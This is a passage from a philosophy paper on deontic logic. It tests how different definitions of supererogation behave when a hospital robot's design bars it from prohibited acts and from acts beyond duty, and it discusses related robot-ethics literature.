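The robot could not discover this by checking its requirements for contradictions, because a proof uses only finitely many premises and any finite set of these requirements is consistent. A logic with quantifiers might expose the problem, since it could express in one sentence that the robot must wait but must not wait for *any* particular length of time.

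This problem is easy to fix in a real robot. If the robot's clock counts in whole seconds, the shortest wait is one second, so there is again a lowest acceptable level. It is harder to justify the general assumption that such a level always exists. McNamara thinks it hard to give a principled defence of the assumption that there is always a best outcome, and the same doubt applies to a least good acceptable one. It therefore seems better to make the existence of a lowest level a condition on particular designs than an axiom of the logic.

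The ban also depends on the choices being comparable. In the case of the two frightened patients, where they are not, sitting with the first patient and not sitting with the first patient are both beyond the call. The design then requires the robot both to sit with the first patient and not to. Unlike the problem about waiting, this contradiction is easy for a prover to find. The contradiction disappears if we redefine BC or MI to allow for incomparable outcomes, and the robot may then sit with either patient.

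### The same ban with other definitions

We can keep the two principles and replace BC with another definition of supererogation. This is a severe test of the new definition, because one that is slightly too broad can leave the robot with no acts it is allowed to perform.

Chisholm's definition does not work for this design, because it makes delivery by the left corridor and delivery by the right corridor each supererogatory. The design therefore excludes both ways of delivering, yet it also requires delivery, because not delivering is prohibited. In the example of the $25 gift, the ban would exclude giving the money to Jones, to Smith or to anyone else in the group, although the giver must give it to one of them.

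Åqvist's definition fails because it counts certain disjunctions as supererogatory, including "the robot stays all night or takes the left corridor" and "the robot stays all night or takes the right corridor". The robot must take the right corridor to avoid the first and the left corridor to avoid the second, so it cannot avoid both.

Hansson's definition works better. If we rank permissible propositions by the lowest acceptable level where they are true, the ban leaves the robot only those at level 1, as in DWE. But if the robot has no medicine to deliver and passes a frightened patient, the ban prevents it from staying with the patient only if staying fulfils some other duty.

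The robot is more polite under Wessels's Format. In the version of the ward example that assigns numbers to moral value and cost, ignoring the greeting is impermissible and staying until the nurse arrives is supererogatory. Only level 2 remains, so the robot has to answer the greeting and then leave.

### Barring what deserves praise

The classical definition makes supererogation depend on praise and blame. We keep the earlier assumptions that, on the ward, staying all night is praiseworthy, answering is neutral and ignoring the greeting is blameworthy. We must also assume that nothing the robot can do at levels 1 and 2, including any compound act, is supererogatory.

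The ban then excludes level 0, because not delivering is prohibited, and level 3, because staying is supererogatory. This leaves levels 1 and 2, so the robot may answer the greeting or ignore it.

We can remove the rudeness by adding a third principle, that the design excludes whatever is suberogatory. Ignoring the greeting is suberogatory on these assumptions, so the robot must now answer. If nothing the robot can do at level 2 is suberogatory, the design leaves all of that level and nothing else, and the robot delivers the medicine, answers and leaves.

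Scheutz, in *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"*, proposes something similar to this third principle. He holds that robots should never perform illegal actions, or legal ones "that are not desirable", so they will need to represent laws, moral norms and even etiquette. His rule does not bar supererogatory acts, so a robot that followed it could still stay all night.

In DWE, we cannot confine the robot to level 2 by also banning permissibly suboptimal acts, DWE's counterpart of suberogation. By the symmetry between MI and MA, a design that excludes whatever is prohibited or permissibly suboptimal requires whatever the maximum involves. If the design also banned acts beyond the call, it would require the robot both to answer the greeting and not to answer it. We need a notion of badness or blame to exclude level 1 without requiring level 3.

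| Rule for the ward robot | Levels left open |
|---|---|
| Nothing prohibited | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Nothing below neutral in EH, if ignoring the greeting is bad | 2 and 3 |
| Nothing prohibited or beyond the call | 1 |
| Nothing prohibited or supererogatory, on the classical definition | 1 and 2 |
| Nothing prohibited, supererogatory or suberogatory | 2 |
| Nothing prohibited, beyond the call or permissibly suboptimal | None |

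The results based on praise and blame depend on exactly how we assign each. Suppose we now decide that answering the greeting deserves some praise, while ignoring it still deserves blame. Answering is then quasi-supererogatory and ignoring is quasi-suberogatory, and the three principles cover neither. The robot is again free to ignore the patient, even though the case for answering has become stronger. A designer can avoid this by excluding every blameworthy optional act, whether or not omitting it deserves praise.

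The fault McNamara found in the classical definition also matters more here. The definition makes it supererogatory for his soldier to hold the safer of her two positions, although that is the least she must do, and presumably also to hold the more dangerous one. If a robot guard were praiseworthy in the same way, the ban would exclude both positions, and because retreating is prohibited, the robot would have no option left. Under McNamara's revised definition, which adds that the act must be beyond the call, the ban excludes only the more dangerous position.

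If nobody can praise or blame a robot for anything, nothing it does is supererogatory under either definition. Barring it from supererogatory acts then adds nothing to the prohibition on wrongdoing, and the robot may still choose any of the three acceptable levels. A hospital that adopted the rule to save batteries would have to state it in terms of BC.

### From the design to the robot's behaviour

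These results concern what the design requires. To prove that the robot *in fact* does nothing prohibited or beyond the call, we need a further premise, that it complies with its design:

DR *p* → *p*.

Suppose that *p* is true and prohibited. Then DR ¬*p* holds, and the premise gives ¬*p*, contradicting *p*. The same argument works if *p* is beyond the call. So whatever the robot does is permissible and not beyond the call. Since the design requires every duty, OB *p* → *p* also follows. These conclusions include the two conditions of 2006 (leaving aside ties and conflicts) and the new one about supererogation.

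The premise must not be an axiom. If it were, necessitation would make it obligatory, giving OB(DR ¬*s* → ¬*s*). On the ward, DR ¬*s* is true in every outcome, because the design is the same whatever the robot does. OB ¬*s* would then follow, so staying all night would be wrong, which contradicts PE *s*. Compliance therefore has to be a factual premise about a particular robot, and engineers have to give us reasons to believe it. Bringsjord and colleagues suggest putting ethical controls into hardware that nobody can alter, which would protect against hackers but not against a mistake in the code.

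### Theorems for judging a candidate logic

To apply the test to another logic, let SU be its operator for supererogation. We add the ban as IM *p* → DR ¬*p* and SU *p* → DR ¬*p*, and assume that at least one outcome complies and that the design has no other requirements. The logic should then prove the following.

| Theorem | Reason |
|---|---|
| SU *p* → PE *p* | An act that violates a duty does not go beyond it. |
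| OB *p* → DR *p* | The ban should never excuse the robot from a duty. This follows from the principle about prohibited acts, applied to ¬*p*. |
| ¬DR ¬*p* → (PE *p* & ¬SU *p*) | Whatever the design leaves open is neither prohibited nor supererogatory. This restates the ban. |
| DR *p* → ¬DR ¬*p* | The robot must be able to comply. Chisholm's and Åqvist's definitions contradict this on the ward. It is not a sufficient test, since the case of ever shorter waits passes it. |
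| IN *p* → (¬DR *p* & ¬DR ¬*p*) | The ban gives no reason to prefer either corridor. In DWE this follows from A4 and A5 when DR coincides with MI. |
| MI *p* → DR *p*, if SU means BC | Anything else would take the robot below the minimum or above it. |

It should *not* prove any of these:

| Non-theorem | Reason |
|---|---|
| SU *p* → OB ¬*p* | With SU *p* → PE *p*, it implies that nothing is supererogatory. |
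| ¬SU *p* | Whether supererogatory acts exist is a question for ethics. |
| DR *p* → OB *p* | With SU as BC, the design requires the robot to ignore the greeting, but morality does not. |
| DR *p* → MA *p* | The design excludes staying all night, but the best outcome involves it. |
| DR *p* → *p* | Robots malfunction, and as a theorem it would make staying all night wrong. |

The status of one more formula depends on the definition of supererogation:

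DR ¬*p* → (IM *p* ∨ SU *p*).

The formula states that whatever the design excludes is either prohibited or supererogatory. It holds in DWE when DR coincides with MI, because the minimum excludes only what is prohibited or supererogatory. But the design also excludes "the robot stays all night or fails to deliver", which is not prohibited, so the formula implies that this disjunction is supererogatory. Anyone who regards this as a defect of DWE should want a logic in which the formula is not provable.

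## Whether machines should go beyond duty

Whether designers should bar a robot from acts beyond duty is an ethical question, and the answer determines which theorems a logic should yield. At least four designs are possible for the ward robot, all of which exclude prohibited acts.

| Design | Principle to add | Levels left open | Status of staying all night |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot does only the minimum | BC *p* → DR ¬*p* | 1 | Beyond the call, and the design excludes it |
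| The robot may choose | None | 1, 2 and 3 | Beyond the call |
| The design requires the best | MA *p* → DR *p* | 3 | Beyond the call, and the design requires it |
| Morality requires the best of robots | MA *p* → OB *p* | 3 | Obligatory |

The robots in the last two rows behave identically, but a robot that delivered the medicine, answered and left would violate its design in the third row and do wrong in the fourth.

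The fourth principle also changes the model, because it can hold for every *p* only if all acceptable outcomes are equally good. The same is true of a moral duty to avoid supererogatory acts. Nothing is then supererogatory, so a ban on supererogatory acts excludes nothing, and the robot has to stay all night.

Bringsjord, who wants self-driving cars to go beyond duty when appropriate, would reject the first design. The fourth has some support too.

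### Best actions without heroes

Scheutz and Arnold (2016), in *Feats without Heroes*, argue that robot ethics focuses too much on what kind of agent a robot should be, such as a hero, a saint or a slave. They would rather ask which action would be best for a robot to perform, and how it could choose that action in a way that people can check.

One of their cases closely resembles the ward robot's night. A domestic robot needs to recharge, but its owner, who has insomnia and severe depression, asks it to sit by the bed all night so that the owner won't "feel alone" or "do something stupid". Staying will damage the robot's battery. In another case, a robot is repairing a road when a child runs in front of a car that cannot stop in time. In a third, a companion robot jumps down to a subway track, lifts a fallen passenger to safety and prepares to slide along the rail ahead of the braking train.

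With perfect information, a robot could calculate which action has the highest expected utility. These cases leave too little time and information for that, so Scheutz and Arnold want the robot to rely on norms. Each norm specifies whether an action or a state of affairs is obligatory or permitted in a certain context. A norm about a state of affairs leaves the means open, so the robot could keep a patient from extreme distress with medicine or with company. When norms compete, the robot has to weigh them, and the owner's crisis may outweigh the battery.

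A human road worker who threw herself in front of the car would be a hero, though her death might also be regrettable because her family relied on her. A robot may have no such ties, no capacity to suffer and no stake in its own survival. Scheutz and Arnold suggest that anything it can physically do to help the child could then count as the correct action, even removing one of its own limbs to use as a tool. They ask whether a robot could ever go "above and beyond", and lean towards thinking that what is heroic for a human may simply be the best action for a robot.

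This is weaker than the principle that robots must always do what is best. Scheutz and Arnold are mostly concerned with urgent needs, and they accept that a robot's best action will often be its expected task. A patient who is frightened but safe has a weaker claim on the robot than an owner who might come to harm. But their norms use only obligation and permission, so they cannot express that staying with the frightened patient would be better and still optional.

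### No self to sacrifice

The inference from "the robot loses nothing" to "the robot has a duty" requires the premise that only a sacrifice can keep a good act from being a duty. Wessels's Format includes this premise. *Supererogation, Sacrifice and The Limits of Duty* argues against the common claim that all supererogatory acts involve sacrifice. People accept that claim because they think the level of sacrifice is what stops these acts from being required. Courtesies, which involve almost no sacrifice, are the easiest counterexample.

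If supererogation does not require sacrifice, a robot's good deed can be optional, but something other than sacrifice has to explain why. The usual explanation is that human limits determine what people can reasonably expect of one another. Pengelly (2023), in *The possibilities of machine morality*, doubts that this explanation works for machines, which do not share those limits, and concludes that machine supererogation, if possible at all, would need a very different justification.

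One possibility is that someone other than the robot bears the cost. If the hospital has no duty to pay for a worn-out battery, letting the robot stay is optional for the hospital. Tóth, Caruana and colleagues (2022) apply the moral categories in this way in *The Dawn of the AI Robots*, classifying uses of AI robots as illegal, immoral, permissible or supererogatory, where a supererogatory use creates excess value. They also argue that accountability spreads across designers, users, companies and governments as robots make more of the decisions and the moral stakes rise.

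On this view it doesn't matter whether the robot has a self. The view also suggests that the bar is permissible, because a hospital that may decline to go beyond its duty may presumably build a robot that never goes beyond that duty on its behalf. The hospital might still do better without the bar.

### The charge of deontic bias

A broader objection is that machine ethics has a "deontic bias". It concentrates on social morality, roughly the rules that people hold one another to, and so works with an impoverished view of moral theory. The bias supposedly has three costs:

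- It weakens the case that machines could be moral subjects rather than mere instruments.
- It leads researchers to overlook rewarding questions.
- It does moral philosophy a disservice by making moral theory look simpler than it is.

Supererogatory acts, which go beyond duty, are familiar and plainly moral, but it is hard to explain what it would mean for a machine to perform one.

The second drawback is the easiest to confirm, since Bringsjord's group still used a logic without an operator for supererogation two decades after McNamara published DWE. The first drawback matters less to a hospital, which may want a reliable delivery robot but not a moral subject.

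Adding BC to a robot's logic would not fully answer the charge, because the objection is also to the assumption that human moral concepts fit machines without substantial revision. This affects DWE less than its rivals, because DWE defines "beyond the call" without mentioning sacrifice, fear or effort. Human limits affect where we draw the line of acceptability, so revising DWE for machines would change the model of the ward but not the axioms. Wessels's definition, which depends on the agent's sacrifice, and the classical one, which depends on praise, would need more revision.

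### The case for a bar

Scheutz and Arnold mention one reason to hold robots back, which is that extraordinary acts could raise people's expectations and make them defer to robots too much. Bystanders might be too awed to help when the robot needs them, and someone on the subway platform might try to copy it. But Scheutz and Arnold call the problem of deference secondary and suggest that a robot might explain its actions and encourage the people around it.

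Anderson and Anderson (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, argue that machines should not act autonomously in domains where people disagree about the right behaviour. If people disagree about whether robots should sit with patients overnight, this principle gives some support to barring robots from doing so. However, it applies equally to disputed duties, and it gives no reason to bar uncontroversial good deeds such as returning a patient's greeting.

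Poor information is another reason for caution. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) describes FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. FROBO can deal with only one of two fires, one in a room containing scarce insulin and the other in a room with an unconscious patient. It predicts that the blockade will last, so it calculates that saving the insulin will save more lives. A more thorough analysis would have shown that the blockade would probably end fairly soon.

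They also imagine a rescue robot that interrupts an emergency tracheostomy because it applies the rule "allow no human to come to harm" literally. The robot classes the interruption as a duty, so a ban on supererogatory acts would not stop it. For FROBO, Szabo and Modgil favour giving more weight to the simple rule of fighting fires where someone is in immediate danger. Scheutz and Arnold also rely on norms when information is limited. Both proposals give reasons to prefer rules to calculation, which is different from preferring that machines do only the minimum duty requires.

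We can add two considerations that do not come from these sources. Unrequested good deeds can use up other people's resources and override their choices. For example, a robot that stays with a patient all night wears out the hospital's battery, and the patient may have wanted to be left alone.

If the robot wrongly wastes the hospital's property or ignores the patient's wishes by staying, then staying is impermissible and so not supererogatory. But a robot could mistake a prohibited act for a supererogatory one, and the best argument for barring robots from going beyond duty is that it limits the damage from such mistakes.

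Unfortunately, a robot can also mistake a duty for a supererogatory act, and the bar then makes it neglect the duty. Suppose the robot has classified an act as supererogatory. Let *a* be the probability that the act is really prohibited and *h* the harm of doing it in that case. Let *b* be the probability that it is really a duty and *k* the harm of omitting it. Let *v* be the average value of the act if it is neither. Compared with letting the robot perform the act, the bar does more good than harm only if

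*ah* > *bk* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*v*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 5%, *b* is 2%, and *h* and *k* are both 100. If *v* is 2, the left side is 5 and the right side is 3.86, so the bar is worthwhile. If *v* is 4, the right side rises to 5.72 and the bar is no longer worthwhile. For courtesies, *a* is close to zero, so the bar would prevent almost nothing. The bar makes most sense for drastic acts that the robot may have misunderstood.

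Another of Scheutz and Arnold's cases shows how easily people could classify the same act differently. A care-home resident in severe pain asks a robot for a painkiller a few hours early. The robot's instructions forbid this without a physician's consent. The physician is away for two hours and has told the robot that an early dose would do no harm, but has not authorised one. Giving the painkiller could plausibly be forbidden, beyond duty or obligatory. Scheutz and Arnold acknowledge that relieving the patient's agony may outweigh the protocol.

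When there is time, it seems better for the robot to ask. The design could let the robot choose outcomes at the lowest acceptable level, plus any better acceptable outcome that the hospital and the patient have agreed to. The agreement should cover whole outcomes rather than single sentences such as *g*, because permission to answer the greeting does not settle whether the robot may answer and also stay, although *g* is true in both cases.

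### When a new option appears

Szabo and Modgil also describe a case in which an unforeseen option makes an act supererogatory. In a simulation, a self-driving car in a one-way tunnel can either drive straight on and kill three pedestrians or swerve sharply into the wall, probably killing its passenger. People judge that it should swerve. The real tunnel turns out to be wide enough for the car to swerve slightly and slide along the wall, which might injure the passenger and seriously injure one pedestrian. Szabo and Modgil argue that a utilitarian would still prefer the sharp swerve, but that it is now supererogatory because the slight swerve is an acceptable alternative.

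This works only if sliding along the wall does more harm overall than the sharp swerve. Szabo and Modgil suggest that it may, but two possible injuries from sliding sound better than a probable death from swerving. The car would also be sacrificing its passenger, and a machine that gives up somebody else's life is about the strongest example one could give for barring machines from going beyond duty.

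The change of status is easy to reproduce in DWE. Let *r* be "the car swerves sharply". In the narrow tunnel, *r* is true in every acceptable outcome, so OB *r* holds. In the wide tunnel, the slide is also an acceptable outcome, though a less good one. The minimum then excludes *r*, but *r* is still permissible, so BC *r* holds and OB *r* does not. A car that may not go beyond the call must therefore swerve sharply in the narrow tunnel and must not do so in the wide one.

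Designers therefore cannot reduce the bar to a fixed list of commands. Suppose there are finitely many levels and we add an acceptable outcome without changing the status or order of the old ones. Then:

- Whatever was permissible is still permissible.
- Whatever was obligatory stops being obligatory if it is false in the new outcome.
- Whatever was beyond the call remains so, unless it is true in the new outcome and the new outcome ranks no higher than the old minimum.

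A new option can also make an old one unacceptable, so even permissions can lapse. In Wessels's example, a €10,000 gift becomes unacceptable once the giver has the chance to add €50.

Åqvist's system uses one ranking for all circumstances, so an obligation holds in every world of a model or in none. A model containing both tunnels therefore cannot make *r* a duty only in the narrow one. The formulas would have to include the tunnel's width. McNamara's models avoid this problem because acceptability and the ranking can vary from world to world. But neither system helps if the model omits an option. If the slide is missing from a car's model, the car would still derive a duty to swerve sharply.

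Szabo and Modgil propose adjusting "moral credences" as circumstances change. Each moral theory gives each action a score, which is weighted by the theory's credence, the share of people who favour it. For FROBO they start with 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for a rule-based theory. Because the prediction about the insulin is unreliable, they multiply the utilitarian weight for that room by 0.1. After rescaling so that the weights sum to 1, utilitarianism has about 0.13 and the rule-based theory 0.87. The robot then chooses the action with the highest weighted total.

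In the tunnel, the new option would lower the credence of the utilitarian verdict on the sharp swerve. Szabo and Modgil do not formalize this or define an operator for supererogation. Their method could change what the car does, but it only ranks actions and does not separate acceptable ones from unacceptable ones. It therefore cannot express that the sharp swerve is better than duty requires.

The method can also favour an action that every theory rates below another. In one example, two versions of utilitarianism score the insulin room 1 and 4, and the patient's room 0 and 3. Their weights are 0.6 and 0.4 for the insulin room and 0.13 and 0.87 for the patient's room, so the weighted totals are 2.2 and 2.61, and FROBO saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil accept this result and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are combined. A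 less charitable explanation is that the patient's room wins because its weights favour the theory that gives both rooms higher scores.

### Kant's imperfect duty to help

Bringsjord expected strict Kantians to resist his hierarchy. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) turns Kant's principle of universal law into a logic, which makes it possible to check whether a Kantian theory has room for acts beyond duty.

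Olson's logic evaluates maxims, which have the form "I will do this for that purpose". To test a maxim, the agent imagines a world where everyone with the same purpose acts the same way, and wills both that world and her own maxim. If a contradiction follows, the maxim is impermissible. For example, if everyone who needed money made false promises to repay it, nobody would believe those promises, and they would no longer be a way to get money.

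The logic's only moral operators are permissible, impermissible and obligatory. One could call a maxim optional if both the act and its omission pass the test, but the logic does not rank optional maxims. So, like SDL, it cannot express the idea that staying all night is better than duty requires.

It does have an imperfect duty, which requires an agent to do something only sometimes and to some extent. Olson proves that an agent may not preserve her own leisure by never helping anyone. Rational agents need help from others to stay alive, so someone who wills a world without help wills that she is not alive. But she has to be alive to will anything, so she must help somebody. Read literally, the theorem requires her to help somebody in order to have leisure, because the definition of obligation leaves the purpose unchanged. The proof would not work for a robot that could run without anyone's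 help, which fits Pengelly's view that human limits shape human moral concepts.

The definitions also go wrong for indifferent choices. Suppose the robot's purpose is to comfort the patient, and its choice of corridor has no effect on this. Taking the left corridor for this purpose is ineffective, so the maxim leads to a contradiction and is impermissible. Not taking it for this purpose is impermissible for the same reason. Olson defines an act as obligatory for a purpose when omitting it for that purpose is impermissible, so taking the left corridor to comfort the patient is both obligatory and impermissible. Anyone adding an operator for supererogation would have to fix this first.

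Imperfect duties also affect how a designer should write the bar. Suppose the ward robot has a duty to sit with a patient on at least one of two nights. If we assess each night separately, leaving is acceptable and sitting with the patient is better, so sitting is beyond the call and the bar excludes it. The robot then leaves on both nights and violates its duty. If we assess both nights together, the minimum is to sit on exactly one of them, which the bar requires.
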